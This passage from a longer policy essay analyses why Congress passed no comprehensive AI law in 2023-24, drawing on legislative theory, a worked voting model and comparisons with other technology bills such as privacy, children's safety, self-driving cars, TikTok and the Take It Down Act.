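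In April 2024, Linda Moore, who led the technology industry group TechNet, similarly told Roll Call (2024) that Congress might enact narrower AI bills before the November election but was unlikely to pass a comprehensive one. Sharma, who wanted restrictions on AI systems that claim to do the impossible, also thought meaningful bills might pass but a comprehensive law was unlikely. Except in the title of Thierer's prediction, the pessimists allowed that a small law might pass, so the claim that no strategy could have produced any statute goes further than most of them did.

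### Why a popular bill can fail

Two theories from political science explain how Congress can fail to pass a law that most of its members would vote for. One comes from Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), which argues that the decisive vote on a bill usually belongs to a member he calls a pivot, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than to the member who completes a simple majority. If the hundred senators lined up from most to least eager for AI rules, the 51st could complete a majority, but the 60th would decide whether the bill reached a final vote.

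Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the order of moves in his model:

1. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts existing law.
2. The filibuster pivot decides whether to let the bill go to a final vote.
3. The president signs or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, Congress can override the president with two-thirds of each chamber.

Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, because that party rarely has 60 senators. Legis1 counts only 101 new laws in the first 534 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, even though Republicans held both chambers and the White House. Divided control still seems to matter somewhat. Crowley and Jacobson cite a finding that the six Congresses between 1947 and 2015 in which each party held one chamber enacted 27% fewer laws than those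 under unified control. Together, these findings suggest that a Democratic House in 2023 would have made an AI statute easier to pass, but the bill would still have needed Republican votes in the Senate.

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party in the House acts as a cartel, whose leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party's members oppose it, even if the bill has enough votes to pass. On this theory, the opinion of the typical House Republican mattered more in 2023 than that of the few whose votes could have given the Democrats a majority.

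### A worked example

The two theories are easier to combine with numbers. Suppose that every possible AI law has a strictness between 0 and 10, with 0 meaning no federal rules, which was roughly the position in 2023. Each person has an ideal strictness, i, and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. Teaching notes from the University of Georgia use this rule to decide whether someone will accept a proposal. A proposed law of strictness x beats having no law if it is closer to i than 0 is:

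|x − i| < |0 − i|, which gives 0 < x < 2i

A person whose ideal is 3 will therefore accept any law below 6. They would prefer a law of 5, which is stricter than they like, to no law.

Suppose a licensing statute has a strictness of 8, a frontier-duties statute 3, and a single-issue statute 1. The ideals in this table are invented to show how the model works and are not estimates of what anyone in Washington wanted.

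| Person | Ideal | Accepts laws below | Licensing (8) | Frontier duties (3) | Single issue (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 7 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median senator | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60th senator | 2 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical House Republican | 1 | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The least willing person with the power to block a law limits how strict it can be, to twice the strictness that person would prefer. The president and the median senator would accept all three laws. The 60th senator would block licensing but accept the frontier duties, so a law requiring tests and incident reports could pass in Krehbiel's model, which has no party leaders. If Cox and McCubbins are right, House leaders would also consult the typical Republican, and only the single-issue law would pass.

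Advocates would therefore change nothing by persuading the median senator to move from 5 to 7. Moving the typical House Republican from 1 to 2, however, would raise the limit from 2 to 4 and make the frontier-duties statute possible. Licensing would need both that Republican and the 60th senator to move above 4.

The model does not support the claim that no law could have passed. If everyone with blocking power wants at least a little regulation, there is always some weak law that they all prefer to nothing. The exception is a blocker whose ideal is exactly 0, because blockers accept only laws less than twice as strong as their ideal. The strongest version of the sceptics' case therefore depends on whether a committee chair or a House leader in 2023 wanted no federal AI rules of any kind.

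A weak law can also fail for reasons the example leaves out. Floor time is scarce, and a leader who only slightly prefers a law to no law has little reason to spend a day on it. Leaders may also worry that the other chamber will make a bill stricter. If the House passed a bill of strictness 1 and the Senate raised it to 3, House leaders could stop it only by publicly killing a bill they had supported, so they might prefer not to take up the bill at all.

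The example assumes that people judge an AI law by itself, but in a large package they may accept a rule they dislike in return for something they want. The TikTok ban passed in such a package. A must-pass bill could therefore have carried an AI law somewhat stricter than the table allows, if the law's supporters had had something to offer its strongest opponents.

### What a shock changes

Hammond argued in his Foundation for American Innovation article that Congress changes policy in sudden bursts, so its past inaction is a poor guide to what it will do. In the model, a shock makes people want stricter rules. If it also affects those who can block a law and are least willing to accept strict rules, the limit on how strict a law can pass can rise very quickly.

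A large enough shock can overcome divided control, as the Congress of 2001 and 2002 shows. One party held both chambers for only a few months of that Congress. Eight of its 35 salient issues arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Binder found that Congress and the president acted on all eight. They failed to act on 34% of the whole agenda, or about 12 issues, all of which must have been among the other 27. Congress therefore failed on about 44% of its ordinary business, close to the long-run average.

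This supports Hammond's view that the chance of passing a bill can rise well above a low base rate. It gives less support to the view that the alarm of spring 2023 should have been enough, because, as with Covid, the harm was already plain when Congress acted. An open letter and a hearing may have raised the average legislator's interest in AI without much effect on the people most inclined to block a bill.

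The view that no strategy would have worked is therefore most convincing when limited to the claim that, without a shock, no strategy was likely to produce a licensing statute. Advocates could not create a shock, but they could prepare for one, and Hammond told his readers to have their policy ideas ready as quickly as possible.

### Leicht's case for holding back

Leicht's essay of December 2024 covers the campaigns for rules on frontier AI in Washington, California and Europe. His main complaint is that the campaigns began before the most dangerous capabilities existed. The proposed laws would therefore have made companies write reports and deal with new officials immediately, while the main benefit would have been the absence of a disaster some years later, which few voters would notice. Leicht thinks laws like this are bound to be unpopular.

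The argument that a law was premature is strongest against licensing, which costs the most, and weaker against a duty to report incidents. It does not apply to a ban on sexual deepfakes or voice cloning, because those practices already had victims in 2023 and a ban could have helped people immediately.

He also thinks that advocates used up their credibility too early. To win support for strict rules they had to describe vivid dangers, and the careful qualifications they usually added were lost in hurried meetings and press coverage. In his example, some decision-makers came to see the risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen as more urgent than the evidence justified. When later research suggested that the risk from existing systems was limited, the advocates who had emphasised it lost credibility. Leicht does not say who these decision-makers were or how many, so it is hard to tell how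 much this damaged advocates' credibility in Congress.

Leicht's evidence about opposition comes from SB 1047, a California bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models, which failed in 2024. Academics who favoured open-source AI and companies outside the leading group mostly kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made large concessions. Leicht expects these critics to be more effective next time, because they now know each other and which arguments to use.

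The advocates' allies also made them easier to criticize. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, opponents could portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs by slowing AI down. Other critics accused the advocates of helping the leading developers write their own rules when safety proposals resembled what those companies wanted.

Most of this happened outside Congress. No licensing bill reached a floor vote in either chamber in 2023, so there was no federal fight comparable to the one over California's SB 1047. The harm to later federal bills is therefore largely an inference from California. Opposition in that state did not prevent all regulation, since California now requires frontier developers to report catastrophes.

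Leicht would have put the effort into AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and build technical expertise. Companies have little reason to fight an institute that imposes no duties on them. Once the institute has earned a reputation, its recommendations will carry weight when legislators next consider a law.

The American institute was less secure than this suggests. Leicht acknowledges that its connection with Biden's executive order endangered it, and an attempt to establish it in law failed. Building institutions may have been wiser than seeking binding rules, but it also required help from Congress, which provided very little.

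### Whether another opportunity would come

Leicht assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually, with moderate harms along the way that alert the public and make a law easier to pass. Some serious researchers expect a sudden jump with no such warning, and he accepts that his case is less persuasive if they are right. He also says that people who believed this was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

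A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance that an early attempt succeeds, and w the chance that another opportunity comes in time. Let s be the chance of passing a law at that later opportunity if nobody has tried before, and d the amount by which an early failure reduces it. The chance of eventually getting a law is then:

if advocates wait: w × s

if they try early: p + (1 − p) × w × (s − d)

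Suppose that p is 5%, s is 40% and d is 10 percentage points. If w, the chance of another opportunity, is 80%, waiting gives a 32% chance of a law and trying early gives about 28%, so Leicht is right. If w is only 20%, waiting gives 8% and trying early gives about 11%. With these invented numbers, the two choices give the same chance of a law when w is about 43%.

The same formulas connect Leicht's view with the belief that Congress would never have acted. If p is zero and failure does any harm, an early attempt can only reduce the chance of a later law. But failure might also help, because an early campaign can leave behind a finished draft and staffers who understand the subject. In that case d would be negative, and trying would be better even with a small chance of success. Leicht grants that the campaigns drew attention to AI risk, but he thinks moderate harms would probably have done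 that anyway.

As the 118th Congress ended, the Center for AI Policy argued that AI development would not slow down "to accommodate political timidity" and that each delay exposed people to more unanticipated risks. That is a good reason to want a law sooner, but it does not show that Congress could have passed one, and Leicht could reply that a failed bill protects nobody.

By then it was also unclear what the next opportunity to pass a law would be. A week after the November 2024 election, Axios (2024) reported that Republicans had little incentive to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they controlled Congress. Brookings suggested that legislators might think they were running out of time to pass AI laws, because the incoming administration was hard to predict. Donald Trump had called AI's capabilities "alarming", which suggested he might be receptive to regulation, but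 he had also promised lighter regulation and the repeal of Biden's order.

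## How Congress has treated other new technologies

"Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said on 16 May 2023, at the hearing where Altman asked for a licensing law, according to Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, wanted Congress to act on AI before the risks became real. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he blames the earlier failure for predators on the internet and toxic content that exploits children. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey made a similar complaint, according to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. In an interview that day, included in Spokane Public Radio's *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology* (2023), Blumenthal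 said Congress shouldn't repeat the mistakes of Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) extends this complaint to a general pattern in which Congress holds hearings, its bills stall in committee, Europe legislates, and California follows. Its examples are social media, privacy, competition and net neutrality (rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites). Because these examples are all failures, they can't show how often Congress fails. Between 2018 and 2025, Congress also passed at least four laws that put enforceable duties on technology companies.

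### Two attempts at a privacy law

The United States has no general law on how companies use personal data. Congress came closest to passing one in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. It would have limited the data companies could collect, let people opt out of some advertising, and made large companies assess their algorithms for harm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on 20 July (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*). The sponsors included the committee's Democratic chair, Frank Pallone, and its senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers.

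The bill never reached the House floor, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California said in September that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and she did not schedule a vote. It was also in trouble in the Senate, where nobody had introduced a counterpart, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022). IAPP's *House subcommittee advances American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reported that Cantwell, whose Commerce Committee would have handled the bill, had flatly opposed it before the House subcommittee voted. According to The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers, House Democrats back compromise to pass historic privacy bill*, a law depended on agreement between Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who both represented Washington State.

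They reached agreement in April 2024 and published a joint draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. By then McMorris Rodgers chaired the House committee, so the chair of the main committee in each chamber supported the bill. A House subcommittee approved the draft in May. The committee's leaders then removed its civil rights provisions and the right to opt out of important decisions made by algorithms, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*.

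Members introduced the revised bill on 25 June, and the committee cancelled its markup with little notice on 27 June, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). The day before the cancellation, House majority leader Steve Scalise told The Hill that there had been concerns "for months". Roll Call's *Privacy bill markup canceled amid multi-front opposition* (2024) reported opposition from both the technology industry and civil rights organisations. The deletions had lost the bill supporters on the left without winning over the Republican leadership.

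In 2026, Republicans on the committee proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state privacy laws with a national standard. IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) describes a June hearing at which Democrats and privacy advocates objected that the bill would weaken stronger state protections. The new committee chair, Brett Guthrie, replied, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate." In July, the Senate health committee voted 22 to 0 to approve a narrower bill on health data from wearable devices and apps, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Neither bill had become law by the autumn.

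### Preemption and the right to sue

Two disputes weakened both general privacy bills, and they come up in most attempts to regulate technology. One is about preemption, or whether a federal law sets a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. Companies that sell across the country usually want a ceiling because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, while states that already have strict laws want a floor. In 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo of California led an effort to make the privacy bill a floor, as IAPP's *Is that a mirage or a real-life bipartisan privacy compromise?* reported. The committee refused, and Eshoo and another California Democrat cast the only votes against the bill.

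The other dispute is about who may enforce the law. A private right of action lets an injured person sue a company instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Consumer groups want this right because regulators have small staffs and can lose interest under a new president. Companies fear it would bring many class actions, including weak ones that are cheaper to settle than to fight. Legislators therefore argue over details such as when the right begins and whether a company's terms of service can force customers into private arbitration. In 2022, the House committee shortened the delay before people could sue from four years to two.

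The obvious compromise is for companies to accept some lawsuits in return for a ceiling on state laws. Both privacy bills included a version of it, and the 53 to 2 vote shows that it can win a committee's support. But it leaves opponents on both sides. Californians disliked the ceiling, Cantwell thought the 2022 bill's enforcement was too weak, and business groups disliked the lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *APRA Markup Cancelation is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024) asked for changes to both the ceiling and the lawsuits, and recommended the laws of Texas and Virginia, where only the state attorney general can sue.

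The earlier worked example cannot fully explain these quarrels because it ranked laws only by strictness. When a bill must also settle preemption and lawsuits, a concession that wins over one person who can block it can lose another. A federal AI law would raise the same questions. The Center for AI Policy had already taken a position on lawsuits by including strict liability in its model bill.

### Children's safety and platform competition

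Blumenthal's remedy for social media was the Kids Online Safety Act, which he wrote with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would make platforms take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent specified harms to minors, such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden voted no because they feared censorship and thought the duties too sweeping, according to National Law Review's *KOSA and COPPA 2.0 Voted Out of Senate* (2024).

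President Biden had promised to sign the bill, so its passage depended on the House. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) reported in September that top House Republicans were holding it back because they thought it heavy-handed and worried that it would lead platforms to suppress conservative content. In December, after the sponsors changed the text, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. urged Speaker Mike Johnson to hold a vote. Colorado Public Radio's *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance* (2024) reports that he did not.

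Two years later, on 29 June 2026, the House passed its own children's package by 267 to 117, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The package replaced the duty of care with a weaker requirement for reasonable policies and procedures. Cantwell called it "bad legislation with a good title," according to *Kids safety package wins House approval* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), and the Senate sponsors said they would not support a bill without the duty. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass his version by unanimous consent, but Paul objected, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Both chambers have now passed children's safety bills by large majorities, but in different Congresses and with different texts, and none has become law.

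These bills had unusually committed campaigners. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) profiles Tammy Rodriguez, who has worked on the issue since her 11-year-old daughter died in 2021 and has pressed Congress for years alongside other bereaved parents. The states have made more progress in court. In August 2026 most of them announced a settlement with Meta that, if a court approves it, would be worth up to about $17 billion and would also change Facebook and Instagram. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress in November to pass the Senate bill, which would let states keep stronger protections.

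Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wanted the American Innovation and Choice Online Act to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platforms. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version by 24 to 20 in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another by 16 to 6 in January 2022. The Biden administration endorsed it, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta lobbied hard against it.

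The bill stalled because Schumer, as majority leader, never gave it a floor vote. Klobuchar said it had enough support to pass, but Schumer doubted it, and without a vote nobody can tell who was right. She and Grassley reintroduced it in 2023, again without success. Restraints on the platforms have since come mainly from antitrust suits, including one that led to a 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Congress had passed no equivalent law by late 2026.

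### Self-driving vehicles

Companies opposed the competition bill, which would have restricted them. Car and technology companies wanted the self-driving bills of 2017, but those also failed. The House bill would have stopped states from setting their own design rules and let regulators exempt more vehicles from federal safety standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*. In return, every manufacturer would have had to submit an assessment of how it was addressing safety. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2017, and the House passed it by voice vote on 6 September.

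In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair John Thune, a Republican, got a similar bill through his committee that autumn. In December he tried to pass it quickly by "hotlining" it, a procedure in which the leaders ask every Senate office whether it objects. Several offices objected, and little floor time remained before the holiday, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). Senator Dianne Feinstein did not want untested vehicles on California's freeways, and the bill would have displaced the state's rules.

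In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Reason, a small group of Democrats then kept the federal self-driving car bill off the Senate floor. One of them was Blumenthal, who five years later regretted that Congress had not acted on social media. He thought the self-driving bill protected the public too little, so his two positions are consistent, but they show that a senator who favours strict regulation can also block a law. The crash also shows that a shock can make a law harder to pass. It increased public concern about self-driving cars, which helped opponents of the only federal bill on them because the bill would have put more of these cars on the road.

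Supporters made a last attempt at the end of 2018. A new draft protected people's right to sue under state law, and the trial lawyers' association said it could accept the wording but later withdrew its support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Supporters also hoped to attach the bill to a must-pass spending measure, but the Senate passed the measure without it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018). Thune acknowledged that the attempt had failed, according to Dodge (2018), *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*.

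The same arguments continued in 2026. In February a House Energy and Commerce panel advanced a new bill by 12 to 11, and its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her name and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Rules for self-driving trucks and buses advanced further because they were part of a $580 billion transport bill, which another House committee approved by 62 to 2 in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) says in its title that the House passed the rules, but it describes only this committee vote. Any of these bills will lapse if Congress does not enact it before January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

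The failure in 2018 mattered less because the federal road-safety agency already had authority over vehicles. In 2021 it used that authority to require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. No federal agency had similar established authority over the developers of AI models in 2023.

### The laws that passed

Congress passed its first major restriction on Section 230 in 2018. Senate investigators had found that Backpage, a classified-advertising website, edited advertisements to hide signs that they offered children for sex, but courts had dismissed victims' lawsuits because of Section 230. The new law, usually known as FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution and let victims and state attorneys general bring some cases that Section 230 had blocked. The main association of internet companies opposed an early version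 but endorsed a revised Senate bill. The House passed the final bill 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018.

The law forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned moved much faster:

- **5 March 2024.** Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in the House.
- **7 March.** The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 50 to 0.
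- **13 March.** The House passed it by 352 to 65.
- **20 April.** The House passed a revised version by 360 to 58, as part of the foreign aid package.
- **23 April.** The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18.
- **24 April.** Biden signed it.

The 2024 TikTok law went from introduction to signature in fifty days, but the campaign against the app was by then about four years old. Trump had tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, and Congress had removed it from government devices in 2022. A broader Senate bill, introduced in March 2023, had stalled. Even in 2024, the Senate did not act on the first House bill for five weeks. Senator Cantwell wanted to give ByteDance more time to sell, and House Republicans included a longer deadline when they added the bill to the aid package.

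The same package banned data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers wrote the ban, and their general privacy bill collapsed two months later. The two proposals are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because they came from the same two people in the same spring. Congress accepted the one that was narrow, aimed at foreign adversaries and part of a package that had to pass.

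The Take It Down Act of 2025, a single-issue AI statute, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. Party leaders put it into a year-end spending agreement, but the agreement failed for reasons unrelated to the bill. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

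Teenage victims and Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for the act, and large platforms endorsed it. It also avoided the two usual disputes, because it has no clause displacing state laws and gives victims no new right to sue. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency, enforces the act against platforms.

The GENIUS Act, also from 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under its licensing system, a company needs approval from a federal or state regulator to issue stablecoins in the United States, and must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. In early May the Senate failed to end debate because Democrats wanted changes. Enough of them supported a revised version for it to pass 68 to 30 in June. The House passed it 308 to 122 in July, and Trump signed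 it the next day.

Cryptocurrency companies wanted this law, and their political committees had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. A licence gave them legal certainty and made it easier to do business with banks. AI developers had much less to gain from a licence in 2023, because they could already train and release models without permission.

One earlier law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, dealt with AI directly but did not bind developers. It coordinated federal research, set up a small White House office, and required the government's standards institute to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It was Hammond's example of an AI law passed as part of the defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. The negotiators had kept the uncontroversial research programme but refused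 to include the repeal, which could have endangered the rest of the bill.

### The cases compared

In this table, a favourable entry is worth one point and "partly" is worth half a point. Needing no new agency counts as favourable. "Partly" under the president's backing usually means the administration supported the bill's aim but didn't press for the bill.

| Measure | Furthest stage | Identifiable victims | Security framing | President's backing | Industry consent | New agency | Must-pass carrier | Points |
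|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy bill, 2022 | House committee | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 2 |
| Privacy bill, 2024 | House subcommittee | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | 1.5 |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Passed Senate | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | 3.5 |
| Platform competition bill, 2022 | Committees in both chambers | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Self-driving bills, 2017–18 | Passed House | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | 2.5 |
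| FOSTA, 2018 | Law | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | 3.5 |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Law | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Law | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Law | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Non-binding law | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |

None of the five failed bills lost a floor vote. Leaders or individual senators either blocked a vote or did not take up a bill the other chamber had passed. Some of these bills had overwhelming support wherever members could vote on them, so the common explanation that Congress is too divided to agree on technology is incomplete.

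Active backing from the president comes closest to distinguishing the bills that became binding law from those that failed. All four binding laws had it, but so did the children's safety and competition bills. The lack of industry consent helps explain why those bills failed. For three of the four laws, the affected companies supported the bill or at least dropped much of their opposition. TikTok fought its law, but it had a Chinese owner and few supporters in Congress. The self-driving bill had the industry's consent, but no president pressed the Senate to pass it, and it failed.

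Identifiable victims help a narrow bill. FOSTA and the Take It Down Act each dealt with one kind of content that hardly anyone would defend. The parents behind the Kids Online Safety Act were at least as sympathetic, but their bill put a general duty on platforms, and legislators could imagine many ways companies might respond to it. The four laws in the table each covered a single subject, namely one crime, one company, one kind of image and one financial product. The table has no column for narrow scope, but it may matter more than some of the features listed there.

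None of the ten measures in the table required a new agency, so the table cannot show whether requiring one makes a bill harder to pass. Sponsors may have avoided new agencies because they expected bills that required them to fail. Two of the successful measures passed as part of must-pass bills, but three binding laws passed as standalone bills.

Nine binding proposals are too few to establish rules. Six features make fifteen pairs, so one pair might well match the results by luck. Hindsight also affects the entries, because a bill's backing looks stronger once the president has signed it. Choosing famous cases leaves out many small bills that failed with little notice. Political conditions differed, too. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency when FOSTA, the Take It Down Act and the GENIUS Act passed. Among the binding laws in the table, only the TikTok law passed when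 control was divided, as it was in 2023.

### How an AI law compared in 2023

The same scoring works for the three sizes of AI statute, based on the situation in 2023. A ban on sexual deepfakes is the example of a single-issue statute.

| Statute | Identifiable victims | Security framing | President's backing | Industry consent | New agency | Must-pass carrier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
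| Licensing | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | 1 |
| Frontier duties | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | 3 |
| Single issue | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | 3.5 |

Licensing scores below every measure in the first table. Supporters could point to threats from AI-assisted weapons and hacking, but opponents could answer that licences would slow American companies competing with China. Biden had not proposed licensing, and although Altman had, IBM's witness at the same hearing wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Even if both uncertain entries had counted in its favour, licensing would have had only two points, the same as the competition bill.

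The GENIUS Act shows that Congress will sometimes pass a licensing law, but stablecoin companies wanted permission to enter a business whose legal status was in doubt, and existing regulators could grant it. Sponsors of an AI bill would have needed to offer companies something else in return for accepting a licensing requirement. The usual offer is preemption of state laws, but states had passed few laws on advanced AI by 2023, so there was little to preempt.

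Frontier duties have the most uncertain score. Four of the six entries are "partly", so the total could be anywhere from one to five. The White House had secured voluntary promises on testing in July 2023, which suggests that both Biden and the leading companies might have accepted a mild legal version, though neither had endorsed a bill. The duties might have been attached to the annual defence bill, but only if the negotiators did not see them as a threat to the rest of it. A short requirement to report test results would have resembled the narrow laws that passed, while a general duty to prevent severe harm would have been closer to the Kids Online Safety Act, but without parents campaigning for it.

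Sexual deepfakes already had known victims in 2023. That October, girls at a New Jersey high school learned that classmates had circulated fake nude images of them, and one of them, Francesca Mani, publicly campaigned for new laws. Biden's executive order the same month directed agencies to work on preventing such images. Cruz and Klobuchar did not introduce a ban, the Take It Down Act, until the following June, when the Congress had a little over six months left, but the Senate passed it before the Congress ended.

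## The congressional calendar and the Senate's AI process, 2023 to 2024

A bill usually needs many months to get through both chambers, even with strong support. The 118th Congress had less time to legislate than its two-year term suggests. House Republicans spent long stretches of 2023 fighting over their Speaker, the national debt and the budget. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's agenda, spent thirteen months preparing for AI legislation before handing the work to the committees.

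### The calendar in the House and Senate

The House could not begin ordinary business in January 2023 until it had a Speaker. McCarthy won early on 7 January, on the fifteenth ballot (Howerter, 2024, *2023 congressional recap*). To win over the last holdouts, he agreed to let any single member force a vote on removing him.

The next dispute was about the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Republicans wanted spending cuts in return for raising it, and the talks lasted until Biden signed a compromise on 3 June. They coincided with the height of public alarm about AI, as Altman's testimony and the extinction statement both came in the second half of May, when congressional leaders were trying to prevent a default that could have come within days. Conservative Republicans who disliked the compromise then voted down a special rule and stopped most House floor business for about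 a week.

Both chambers passed their versions of the defence bill in July, and members left Washington for August. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2023) records nine days in session for each chamber that month, but the Senate met for only 10 minutes in total and the House for 24. These were pro forma sessions, which the chambers hold because the Constitution forbids either to adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent.

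Federal agencies were due to run out of money at the end of September. On 30 September McCarthy passed a short funding extension with mostly Democratic votes, and three days later eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove him. The House had never removed a Speaker before. Republicans chose and abandoned three other candidates before the House elected Mike Johnson on 25 October, so the House could not pass legislation for 22 days.

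The funding extension ran to 17 November 2023. Congress then postponed the deadlines to January and February 2024, and later to March. Biden signed the last of the year's spending bills on 23 March, almost six months late. After the summer recess, members had three weeks in September 2024 to pass another extension before leaving to campaign.

The last two columns of this table are estimates of how much room each chamber had for a bill with organised opponents.

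| Period | Main business | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2023 | Speakership, debt ceiling | Little | Some |
| June and July 2023 | End of the debt dispute, defence bill | Some | Some |
| August 2023 | Recess | None | None |
| September 2023 | Spending deadline on the 30th | Little | Some |
| October 2023 | No Speaker from the 3rd to the 25th | Almost none | Good |
| November and December 2023 | Spending deadline, final defence bill | Little | Some |
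| January to March 2024 | Repeated spending deadlines | Little | Some |
| April to July 2024 | Foreign aid, early work on the next budget | Good | Good |
| August to 11 November 2024 | Recess, spending extension, campaign | Little | Little |
| 12 November 2024 to 3 January 2025 | Lame-duck session | Agreed bills only | Agreed bills only |

### How long a contested bill would have taken

The Senate is the slower chamber for a contested bill. After senators vote to limit debate, opponents can still insist on up to 30 more hours of consideration. If they did so on both the motion to take up an AI bill and the bill itself, they would use 60 hours. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate met for about 487 hours in the first seven months of 2023, or roughly 70 a month. Opponents could have used most of an average month's floor time, although senators who expect to lose often agree to a shorter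 debate.

The Senate had those hours in the autumn. It met for about 103 hours in September and, according to the Congressional Record, about 179 hours in October and November combined. The House and Senate were each in session for 32 days in October and November, but the House had no Speaker for over a third of those two months.

House leaders can get a bill they want through floor debate in an afternoon. The House passed the first TikTok bill eight days after its introduction, under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes. The turmoil of 2023 hurt an AI bill's prospects mainly by taking up the leaders' attention and making McCarthy, and then Johnson, cautious about dividing their party.

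If a senator and a House member had introduced a finished bill in the week of Altman's testimony, and committees in both chambers had approved it by the end of September, the Senate could have debated it in October or November 2023. The House would probably not have reached it before April 2024, and the chambers would have had until the end of July to agree on a text before members turned to the election campaign. If they had introduced it in January 2024 instead, the Senate could have taken it up in June or July and the House in September at the earliest, leaving the final agreement to the lame-duck session. Congress therefore had time for one serious attempt at a contested law, and a sponsor who started late would have had no time to recover from a setback.

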